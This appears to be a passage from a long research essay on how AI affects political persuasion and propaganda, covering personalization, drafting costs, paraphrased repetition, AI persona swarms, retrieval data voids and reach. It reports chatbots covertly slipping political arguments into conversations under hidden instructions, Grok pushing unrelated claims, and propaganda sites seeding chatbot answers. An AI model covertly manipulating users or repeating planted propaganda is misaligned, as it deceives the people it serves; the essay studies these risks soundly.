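Older research gives some support to the case for psychological data. Simchon and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 702 experimental tests of matching messages to people's motivations, which found an average correlation of 0.17 between matching and persuasion. That is considerably larger than any effect in the UK experiments. But the review covers persuasion in general, so it doesn't show that a language model can achieve an effect of that size in politics, or that its matched messages would persuade people more than a strong generic one.

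Teeny thinks demographics leave out individual likes and dislikes. In his example, an advertiser might show a science-fiction fan a commercial for a fantasy film, assuming that the genres are similar, without knowing that this fan can't stand dragons and elves. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), an article about Teeny's work, describes such preferences and values as more useful than broad demographic categories.

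In the tram campaign, the equivalent would be knowing that a resident dreads two years of roadworks. The UK experiments gave chatbots this sort of information, in the person's own words, and it added very little. The line between demographic and psychological data is also less clear than the exchange in PNAS suggests. Kellogg Insight counts beliefs and political ideology as psychological, and ideology was one of the facts GPT-4 could be given in 2024, when it proved no more useful than the others. Tailoring to personality and moral values remains largely untested in politics.

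Hackenburg and Margetts make a good practical point about what campaigns know, but it may not hold for long. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which software judged people's personality from 300 Facebook likes more accurately than their spouses did. Teeny expects chat histories to become another source of personal information, because people confide in chatbots. A company that runs a chatbot could then have far more information about a voter than any campaign's database contains.

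However, inferred traits are often wrong for a given person, so a campaign that had to guess them would gain less from personalization than an experiment that asks participants about their personality.

### Chatbots that adapt without a profile

The 0.43 pp gain in the UK experiments came from knowing some things about a person in advance, not from adapting to them during the conversation. If the resident mentions the roadworks in her first reply, a chatbot without her file can also respond to them. A chatbot that gets people to talk about themselves could therefore personalize a great deal while gaining almost nothing from advance information.

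In the same experiments, conversations were about 3 to 3.6 percentage points more persuasive than written messages, which gives a rough ceiling for how much that adaptation might add. If adapting to the person explained the whole difference, the effect of personalization in the broad sense would be several times the headline figure. But conversations also take longer, hold people's attention and can include many more claims, so adaptation probably explains only part of the difference.

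Researchers could measure the effect of responding to the individual with a conversational version of false targeting. One group would talk to a normal chatbot. Another would get replies the chatbot had written for someone else with a similar opinion, matched for length and number of claims. The difference between the groups would estimate the effect, although replies that ignored a direct question might irritate people and inflate the estimate.

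The UK result is strong evidence that giving a chatbot a short profile of the user adds little to political persuasion, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot would persuade just as well if it made the same argument to everyone. Akbulut and colleagues carefully describe the finding as a small effect of personalizing arguments with demographic data or initial attitudes.

### How few studies isolate personalization

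Averaging the existing studies can't settle the question of personalization. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* narrowed 112 separate records found by May 2025 to 7 studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. Overall, AI and human persuaders were about equally effective. Only one of the 12 estimates came from a personalized AI, in the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

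That scarcity is partly a result of the selection rules. The meta-analysis included only studies that compared AI with human persuaders. This excluded the 2024 GPT-4 experiment, in which nobody read a human-written message, although a study without human persuaders can still be well designed for isolating personalization. Most of the included studies don't measure the effect of personalization, because their AI addressed everyone in the same way or had no information about the person.

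Studies of personalized chatbots often lack a necessary control group, people who talk to a non-personalized chatbot. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes a series of political experiments in which chatbots tailored their answers to people's stated preferences. The researchers added this control group only in the fourth experiment.

Teeny and Matz returned to the subject in 2026 with *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a review of the research. It proposes classifying studies by where the personal information comes from, what type it is, how complex the personalization is, and how the message reaches people (for example, as text or video, once or repeatedly). One gap it identifies is that most studies have tailored messages to a single trait, although a model could combine several.

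These four categories help explain why results differ, but as Kellogg Insight describes them, none covers the comparison message or the outcome. The article says a common theme of the research is that individualized messages do better than generic ones. Sorting the studies by comparison message and outcome makes that claim hard to maintain.

| Study | Facts about the person | Generic version by the same AI? | Main outcome |
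|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics, party, ideology | Yes | Attitude |
| Argyle and colleagues | Background and party | Yes, for written messages | Attitude |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, later also demographics | Yes, in conversation | Attitude |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics and political affiliation | Yes, but the headline figure uses a human | Attitude |
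| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Yes | Donations |
| Matz and colleagues | Personality, moral values, motivation | In one of seven experiments | Ratings and willingness to pay |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | No | Ratings |
| Dalmiere and colleagues | Individual profile | No | Attitude |

The studies that measured attitudes and compared personalized messages with a generic one based the personalization on demographics, politics or stated opinions. The studies that used personality mostly compared matched messages with mismatched ones and asked people for ratings. The two groups differ in the type of data, the comparison and the outcome, so these studies can't show whether personality matching looks better because the data are richer or because the tests are easier to pass.

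The missing experiment would tell a current model about people's personalities and moral values, have it argue for a policy, and compare the change in their attitudes with the effect of a strong generic message and of a message tailored to the wrong traits. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 2,500 people per group would be enough to detect a gain of 2 percentage points four times out of five.

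## What cheap production and repetition change

If personal data adds so little to a message, AI may help propagandists mainly by letting them produce more messages. Gen. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters in August 2025 that AI lets people create and deliver propaganda "at a speed, at a scale that we've never seen before", according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025).

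The volume argument rests on four premises: AI-written text is about as persuasive as what propagandists already use, it costs far less to produce, cost is what used to limit their output, and more output gives them more influence. The argument can hold even if AI is no better than a human writer, because the number of messages can grow while the effect per exposure stays the same. The evidence is good for the claims about persuasiveness and production cost, mixed on whether cost was the limit, and weakest on whether more output brings more influence.

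### Propaganda written by GPT-3

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared AI text with six propaganda articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably run by Iran or Russia. For each article, the team gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, a sentence or two stating the main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on each topic, and the team discarded drafts only if they were too long or too short.

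In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, 8,221 American adults each read articles on two of the six topics. They then said whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. As a control, they also gave their opinion on the other four topics without reading anything.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
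|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, with better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, with better instructions and only the best article on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles were slightly less persuasive than the propagandists'. After a person removed the two that failed to make the intended claim, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

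These effects are measured as shares of people who agree, so they can't be compared directly with the much smaller effects of 6 or 8 points in other experiments, which used a 0 to 100 scale. Most readers had probably also never thought about whether Saudi Arabia would pay for the wall, and it is easy to accept a claim about something you have no opinion on. The comparison between the AI and human articles is therefore more informative than the size of either effect. Both kinds of article were about equally persuasive across social groups, so a propagandist would have had little reason to tailor them.

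Other early research supports this. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites an experiment in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true. They were slightly worse at recognizing false tweets written by GPT-3 (average score 0.89) than those written by humans (0.92). Newer models have matched or beaten expert human persuaders in conversation, so there is little reason to doubt that AI can write propaganda at least as persuasive as ordinary propaganda.

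### What a post costs

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much money a propagandist would save by having a model draft short social media posts and a person check them. The calculation compares two costs:

*cost of a human-written post = w / L*

*cost of an AI-assisted post = (w / (α × L) + IC) / p*

Here *w* is the hourly wage and *L* is the number of posts a person can write in an hour. The speedup *α* is how many times faster a person can generate and check a draft than write a post. *IC* is the cost of running the model for one draft, and *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. Dividing by *p* accounts for the drafts the person throws away.

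Musser took wages and output from job advertisements and news reports about Russian propaganda outfits, which paid $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour. At those rates, the average human-written post cost about 44 cents. Generating one draft with a model cost 0.06 to 2.4 cents at 2023 prices. Musser assumed a speedup of 2 to 10 times, based on studies of programmers working with AI, and repeated the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of these values.

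Using the middle of each range, a person paid $5.47 an hour who writes 15 posts an hour produces each post for 36 cents. If that person can check drafts six times as fast as they can write posts, each check costs 6.1 cents, and the model adds about one cent per draft. If three quarters of the drafts are usable, the cost per usable post is 7.1 / 0.75, or about 9.4 cents. Across all the combinations of values, a model with that share of usable drafts reduced writing costs by about two thirds on average. Over 10 million posts, the savings came to about $3 million, with a 95 percent interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

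On average, AI became cheaper than human writers once 25 percent of its drafts were usable (95 percent interval 12 to 51 percent). Because running the model costs so little, the break-even point depends almost entirely on how much faster people can check a draft than write a post. If they can check drafts four times as fast, they can throw away three out of four and still break even.

Cheaper models would hardly change the result. In the example, a free model would lower the cost of a post only from 9.4 to about 8.1 cents, because the rest pays for the person's time. Removing the person would lower it to about a cent. In 2023, Musser thought most campaigns would still want somebody to check the posts, except perhaps those that only wanted to distract people. That judgement is probably more dated now than any other part of the analysis.

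The calculation shows that AI saves money under almost any plausible assumptions. Some AI researchers had argued that it might not, because propaganda was already so cheap, as Musser explains in a summary for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Still, $3 million isn't much for a government that publishes 10 million posts, and the saving is only on writing. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the content.

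Cheaper writing increases a campaign's output less when the campaign has other large expenses. If a third of the cost of each post is writing and the rest is fake accounts and distribution, cutting the writing cost by two thirds lowers the total cost by 22 percent. The campaign could then publish about 29 percent more posts on the same budget. If writing were its only expense, it could publish three times as many.

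AI companies can reduce propagandists' savings by detecting them and closing their accounts, but only to a limited extent if a freely downloadable model is nearly as good. Musser estimated that if a company's model produced usable drafts 75 percent of the time and an open model 70 percent, monitoring could add at most $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts, because beyond that the propagandist would do better to switch to the open model.

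### Was cost the limit?

Several governments were already posting on a huge scale before language models were good enough to help. Using data that Twitter released on fake accounts between 2018 and 2021, Musser estimated that accounts linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, and accounts linked to Turkey about 15 million. Musser also cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million social media comments a year.

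Some of this was very easy to produce. Many of the Egyptian and Saudi posts were automated quotations from the Quran, and propagandists have long posted the same text from many accounts. Campaigns could already produce large numbers of posts this way, but original text that suited their purpose was harder to get.

DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website, offers a rare look at a real operation before and after it began using AI. The site posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists, to spread false stories about Ukraine. For *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, it copied articles almost word for word from a few other outlets. After that, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite them. The researchers could date the change because the operators accidentally published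 some of the model's notes, including one that described an article as favouring Republicans and Trump.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before those months as their baseline, which makes the estimate more cautious. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staff. The war between Israel and Hamas also began less than three weeks after the switch and gave news sites more to publish.

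If AI did cause the increase, it was probably by giving the site more suitable material to publish. Savings on writers can't have been the main reason, because the site had hardly been writing anything. It had depended on a few highly partisan sources whose articles already had the right slant. With AI, it could take articles from Fox News or Russian state media, translate them where necessary and add the slant itself. The range of topics also grew. The site used AI to score articles for importance too, presumably to help decide which ones to publish.

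To find out whether the articles had become less convincing, Wack and colleagues picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after. They showed them to a sample of Americans and analyzed responses from 880 of them. Both sets made people more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by only about one point out of 100. A small loss of persuasiveness is still possible, but there was no sign of a large one.

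Publishing more articles did not necessarily bring in more readers. Wack and colleagues think most of the articles were there to make the site look like a working news outlet, rather than to persuade anyone directly, so that people would believe the few stories the operators had made up. One of these stories claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

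Two members of the team, Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, have since measured how far such stories spread. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview by Jackson and Hendrix (2026), they describe tracking 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance, including the yachts. They counted posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy together with a word such as "yacht" or "Cartier", which had almost never appeared alongside his name before. In the week after a story came out, it accounted for an average of about 8 percent of all posts about him.

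Linvill argues that the campaign tried to change what people talk about, not necessarily what they believe. Politicians may then mistake the talk for public opinion. The study doesn't measure belief, so it can't show whether anyone was persuaded. It is also weak support for the volume argument, because the campaign produced only 11 stories in a year and a half and used social media influencers to spread them, much as marketing companies do.

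### More content, little attention

*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report from Graphika, a company that tracks influence campaigns, compared researchers' predictions about AI with what nine campaigns had done, most of them linked to Russia or China. AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but the quality was generally poor, with bad grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and websites built from the same template. Judging by likes, comments and shares, few real users paid attention.

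CopyCop, a Russian operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and got very little engagement. Falsos Amigos, a network probably based in China, used 11 websites and 16 social media accounts to republish articles from Chinese state television in several languages. Some of its pictures still carried the broadcaster's logo. Operation Undercut targeted Moldova's 2025 election with AI-generated cartoons and videos, but almost nobody outside its own network seems to have reacted to them.

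This is good evidence that a campaign can produce a lot of content and still fail, but weaker evidence that nobody saw the content. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, had made more than 4,500 videos by 2023 and received 120 million views, or around 27,000 per video. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy count it as a failure because some videos had no comments and many of the comments on others seemed to be fake. But most people who watch a video don't comment on it. If only a tenth of the views came from real people, that would still be 12 million views.

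They also mention that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, judged that CopyCop had achieved very high visibility. Both assessments could be right, because few people may react to the operation's own posts while influencers and politicians spread a handful of its stories to a large audience, as they did with the yacht story.

Graphika could only study campaigns that somebody had discovered, and clumsy ones are easier to discover. A campaign with fluent text and believable accounts might do better and never appear in such a report. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian one planted articles and posted comments in bulk. The same month, DiResta (2026) concluded in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign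 propaganda, but that its influence on public opinion remains in question.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

Producing many drafts can also make each exposure more persuasive, if a campaign tests them and publishes only the strongest. In the GPT-3 experiment, 24.4 percent of people who read nothing agreed with the claim. When GPT-3 had better instructions, 46.4 percent of readers agreed on average, and 52.7 percent of those who read the best of the three articles on each topic agreed. Some of the gain from choosing the best articles is luck, because Goldstein and colleagues picked them using the same survey answers they used to measure the effect.

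The benefit of extra drafts depends on how well the campaign can tell them apart. If their true effects follow a bell curve, then

*expected gain over an average draft = m × s² / √(s² + e²)*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects, *e* is the standard error of the test for each draft, and *m* is how far the highest of a given number of random draws usually lies above the average, in standard deviations. For 10 draws *m* is about 1.54, for 100 it is 2.51, and for 1,000 it is 3.24.

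Suppose the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the campaign can afford to survey 100,000 people, whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

| Drafts tested | People per draft | Standard error | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.25 pp | 1.5 pp |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.79 pp | 2.0 pp |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.5 pp | 1.2 pp |

Going from 10 drafts to 100 helps, but with 1,000 the test becomes so noisy that the winner is often ahead only by chance. AI makes the drafts almost free, but the campaign still needs 100,000 people to test them on. The gain of 2 percentage points is still several times what personal information added in the UK experiments. It depends on the invented spread of 1 percentage point, and drafts that all make the same argument would vary less, leaving the campaign less to gain from picking the best one.

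A campaign could avoid the survey by using likes and shares as its test, but these measure engagement, not persuasion.

### Repeating a claim in different words

Producing more messages might also persuade people by exposing them to the same claim repeatedly. Psychologists have found many times that people are more inclined to believe a statement they have encountered before. This is called the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar information is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Repetition can also make a claim seem more widely accepted.

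Too much repetition can backfire if people notice that somebody is trying to persuade them. Identical posts from many accounts, a tactic known as copypasta, make the attempt easy to notice. A language model can word the post differently for each account.

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether AI paraphrasing makes repetition more effective. They collected duplicated posts from two disinformation campaigns on Twitter. One promoted the false claim that the 2020 US presidential election had been stolen, and the other promoted the claim that a powerful elite was exploiting the COVID-19 pandemic for profit and power. They used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the posts, which made the vocabulary 44 percent more varied but barely changed the meaning.

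The researchers then randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to three groups of about 400. One group saw identical copies of a message, another saw AI paraphrases of it, and a control group saw posts without it. In the two repetition groups, seven of the ten posts about each campaign made the same point. Right afterwards, people rated how true they found the exact claim from the posts, a related claim and the campaign's broader story. They also estimated how many others agreed with the broader story and said how likely they were to share a post.

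| Outcome | Identical copies, compared with control | AI paraphrases, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | +0.01 | +0.13 |
| Belief in a related claim | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Belief in the broader story | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Perceived consensus | +1.20 | +1.73 (significant) |
| Willingness to share | −0.19 (significant) | −0.06 |

Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief in anything. The largest increase from paraphrases was 0.13 points on a six-point scale, or about 2.7 points out of 100. Its confidence interval runs from a tiny decrease to an increase of almost 6 points out of 100, so the experiment can't rule out an effect as large as that of a good generic message.

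The paraphrases made the false stories seem more widely accepted, while the copies had no statistically significant effect. Dash and colleagues emphasise this contrast in their summary, but it doesn't show that paraphrasing works better. When they compared the two groups directly, perceived consensus differed by 0.53 points (p = 0.49). The copies may have had nearly the same effect and just missed the threshold for significance.

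Paraphrasing also failed to hide the attempt to persuade. On a six-point scale, people rated the posts' intent to persuade at 5.14 for copies and 5.20 for paraphrases. The intent was probably obvious either way, because seven of the ten posts made the same point. Identical copies put people off sharing, while paraphrases had no significant effect. That difference would matter to a campaign that relies on its audience to spread the message, but the direct comparison between copies and paraphrases was again not significant (p = 0.075).

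The overall averages may hide differences between people. Compared with the control group, the paraphrases increased belief in the exact claims by 0.30 points more among Republicans than among Democrats, and they also produced a larger increase in Republicans' sense that others agreed. The effect on estimates of consensus was larger for people who knew little about a story. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the difference in belief had a p-value of 0.046, so it needs to be confirmed before anyone relies on it.

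Dash and colleagues think they measured a lower bound, because people saw the posts only once, whereas a real campaign could spread them over weeks. Repetition works better when there is time between exposures. The topics also made persuasion harder, because by 2024 most Americans had heard these stories and made up their minds. But few people's feeds consist mostly of one campaign's posts, and someone who sees two paraphrases in a month among thousands of other posts might not be affected.

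For this to work, a campaign also needs to reach the same people repeatedly, and producing more text doesn't guarantee that. If it publishes 500,000 versions of a post about the tram line and each resident sees one, nobody has seen the message repeated. Ten versions would be plenty if everybody saw all ten. Paraphrasing may help indirectly, because platforms can suppress duplicate posts but would have more trouble recognizing reworded ones. The AI-text detectors that Dash and colleagues tried on the stolen-election posts were right only 51 to 64 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

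### Faking agreement

A campaign with enough accounts could try to make an opinion look popular. Agreement between people is useful evidence when they have reached their views independently. Suppose ten people each have a 60 percent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If all ten independently give the same answer, the odds that it is correct are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If one person controls all ten accounts, the odds are only 1.5 to 1, but a reader who thinks the accounts are independent will be far too confident.

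In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that AI could create a false impression of public agreement on a large scale. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a common goal in different words, and adapt to people's reactions. A swarm would need little human supervision and could work on several platforms at once. Its personas could join different communities and support each other's posts, making it seem that people of all political views agree.

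The article is a policy argument and reports no new experiment. Its authors distinguish what has happened from what they expect, and they say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond.

| Subject | What Schroeder and colleagues document | What they forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Russia's human-run Twitter campaign in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout | AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held such campaigns back |
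| Elections | Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the US | Occasional fakes give way to constant manipulation that adapts to its audience |
| Agreement | Simple bots already copy messages to make them look popular | Varied personas create a false consensus that people can't distinguish from a real one |
| Testing | Models can write persuasive, tailored text | Swarms run millions of small experiments and spread the versions that work |
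| AI training data | Pro-Kremlin sites publish duplicate articles that few humans read | Future models learn the false stories and repeat them |

The Russian example supports the forecast less than it may seem to. Schroeder and colleagues cite research finding that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the campaign's content. More posts would not have helped the campaign much if they had gone to the same 1 percent. Schroeder and colleagues do argue that swarms would be better at finding and entering new communities, which would increase reach.

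It is also unclear how much using many personas would add to plain repetition. Dash and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating a claim made it seem more widely accepted, by about as much when one source repeated the same words as when several sources each phrased it differently. If people keep such poor track of who said what, a campaign gains little from inventing many personas. But they also cite research suggesting that people give less weight to messages they recognize as coming from the same source, in which case the personas would help.

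*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) describes a simulation in which spreading a message across many sources had no reliable advantage when the amount of exposure was the same. However, the audience consisted of AI agents, which may not respond to apparent agreement as people do.

In an experiment reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents joined groups of people who were developing shared conventions. A small proportion of agents helped the group agree sooner without changing what it agreed on. Larger proportions could also change what it agreed on, but the effects did not grow steadily with the number of agents. The researchers connect their findings to the warning about swarms. However, their groups were settling on common language, where the goal is to match what others say. People have more reason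 to resist a group's view on subjects such as abortion or immigration.

A campaign can also fake agreement without writing anything. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, Renée DiResta describes how political actors use fake accounts to like and share posts, so that ordinary users think a position has more support than it does. Language models can make these accounts more believable by writing posts for them, but the campaign still has to create the accounts and keep platforms from removing them.

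### Writing for machines

People may publish large amounts of text that hardly anyone reads so that AI models will be trained on it. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that publish the same articles on hundreds of web domains. The sites are awkward to use and get few human visitors, which suggests that their purpose is to get the articles into AI companies' training data.

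False claims can also enter a chatbot's answers without retraining, because many chatbots search the web before they reply. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that mainstream news outlets had barely covered. GDI checked whether 128 answers from each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites, and about seven in ten did for each model.

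GDI, which monitors online disinformation, chose subjects on which the models were likely to fail, so the rate for ordinary questions would be much lower. Few people may ask about such subjects. But when nobody else has written about a subject, a propagandist doesn't need much volume, because a single article may be all the chatbot finds. Someone who asks about the subject then gets the propagandist's claim from an assistant they may trust more than an unfamiliar website.

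## How many people the messages reach

Articles can only persuade people who read them, however many a propagandist publishes. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps. A person first receives a message, by coming across it and paying enough attention to take it in, and then accepts or rejects it. Receiving a message counts as an exposure, and acceptance determines the effect per exposure.

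Survey experiments guarantee the first step. Researchers pay people to read a text or talk to a chatbot, so everyone in the persuasion group receives the message. Outside a survey, many people don't:

*average shift in a population = share who receive the message × average effect on those people*

People who follow politics receive the most political messages and tend to have the firmest opinions, so a survey experiment on a cross-section of voters can overstate a message's effect on the people who receive it in daily life. Suppose half of all voters are politically engaged. Half of these voters receive a given message, and it moves them by 2 pp. Only 5 percent of the other voters receive it, but it moves them by 10 pp. A survey experiment that shows everyone the message would find an average effect of 6 pp. Multiplying this effect by the 27.5 percent of all voters who receive the message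 in daily life gives a shift of 1.65 pp. The true shift is 0.75 pp, less than half as much, because most of the people who receive the message are engaged voters, whom it moves less.

### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of both steps in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They began with two survey experiments on Prolific, with 10,417 people in total.

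In the first, the researchers tried to persuade people that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that public colleges charge state residents. Some people talked to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing talented students who could not afford college, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. It made no difference whether the chatbot said it was an AI or claimed to be human.

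The second experiment covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and replaced the teacher with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the advertisements, which were ahead by 0.06 points on the five-point scale.

That parity is already out of date. Three of the same researchers have since tested seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements and that Claude models were the most persuasive.

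For the 2025 cost estimate, the researchers used the first experiment. Both the chatbot and the teacher had raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 after five weeks. They took the 5 points as the lasting effect and counted each additional supporter as a persuaded voter. Then

*cost per persuaded voter = cost per exposure / share of exposed people who change sides*

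To find out what a conversation costs, they recruited people in three ways. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people wrote at least one message. Including 5 cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. They then offered people $1 to take part, which brought in 102 people for $264.35. On Prolific, a conversation costs about $2.39, including the participant's payment.

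| How the campaign gets an exposure | Cost per exposure | People persuaded per 1,000 exposures | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 50 | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 50 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | 50 | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.5 | $100 |

The last row depends on a guess about how much of a video's effect would remain on YouTube, where people half-watch advertisements and so should be harder to persuade than in a survey. The researchers asked 17 academics and campaign professionals for an estimate, and 12 answered. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one persuaded voter per 2,000 viewers. At 5 cents per viewer, that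 comes to $100 per persuaded voter.

At these prices, persuading a voter on YouTube costs $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives, or about $7 if 14 percent survives. The advertisement becomes cheaper than every chatbot method once slightly more than 2 percent survives. In Google's data, the price per viewer is less than a cent, compared with the 5 cents that campaign professionals reported from the 2024 election.

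The researchers did not lower their estimate of the chatbot's effect, although they acknowledge that people on Prolific engaged with it more than people who came from Meta. They also counted anyone who wrote at least one message as having had a full conversation, while the typical participant in the experiment wrote four. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least two messages after being offered $1 raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to about $73.

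All of these choices favour the chatbot. That is reasonable for a study of risk, because it shows that chatbots are only moderately cheaper than advertising even on a generous estimate. But it doesn't show that chatbots are the better buy for a campaign. Newer models would cost less per persuaded voter than the table suggests, since doubling the effect of a conversation halves that cost. The effect would still have to double several times to match an advertisement at $7.

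The journal version, published in 2026, changes little. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the journal version puts the cost of chatbot persuasion at $48 to $75 and still gives $100 for traditional methods. It also gives 5,150 participants for the first experiment, compared with 5,198 in the text of the preprint. Only the lower figure fits the total of 10,417, since the second experiment had 5,267 participants.

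The number of people a campaign can reach matters as much as the price. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States. If all of them talked to the chatbot, the campaign would gain about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the $1 offer, and 0.9 percent of them wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million Americans would gain 57,000 votes for roughly $4 million.

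Chen and colleagues conclude that traditional methods are much easier to scale, which fits the Prolific figure better than the Meta one. But the Meta projection assumes that half of American adults would respond like the first 8,253 people to see the offer. The researchers suspect the projection is too high, because people are more willing to respond to a university than to other organizations.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

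A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to pay to reach people, because its users start the conversations. It could tell the chatbot to slip political arguments into its answers. Something like this happened in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

Velez and colleagues tested a subtler version in their experiment on universal basic income. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, or about one in 1,100. Participants used a chatbot built to resemble commercial ones, with web search, voice and image features. They could import a summary of their preferences from the chatbot they normally used. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups.

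The chatbot used by 1,422 people had confidential instructions to argue against their existing view of a basic income. It had to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation, then mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this at most once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. The other 1,738 people had an ordinary chatbot, and 632 of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Everyone received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

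The researchers chose an easy topic for the chatbot, basic income. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have supported similar ideas, and it relates to everyday worries about money. Even so, eight weeks of covert arguments had only about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation, 0.034 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.000 to 0.069) against 0.36. In the hypothetical ballot, covert persuasion gained 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7).

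Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see basic income mentioned. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end of the study, 60 percent had seen basic income mentioned at least once. It came up in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

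Participants in the covert group had about 65 conversations each. If every conversation had had the same 3.4 percent chance of including the subject, nearly 90 percent of participants would have encountered it. The actual share was lower, evidently because people who often talk about money and work gave the chatbot repeated openings to raise the subject, while many others gave it none.

### Why the covert arguments did so little

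Missing exposures explain only part of the gap between 0.034 and 0.36. Being in the covert group raised people's chance of having at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only people who had such a conversation, the effect on them was

*0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations*

Among people whom the arguments reached, the open conversation was still about five times as persuasive. The remaining factor of about two in the tenfold gap came from people whom the arguments never reached.

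A passing mention is a much weaker exposure than a conversation about the subject. Covert conversations contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in open ones. That fits the UK experiments, in which conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive.

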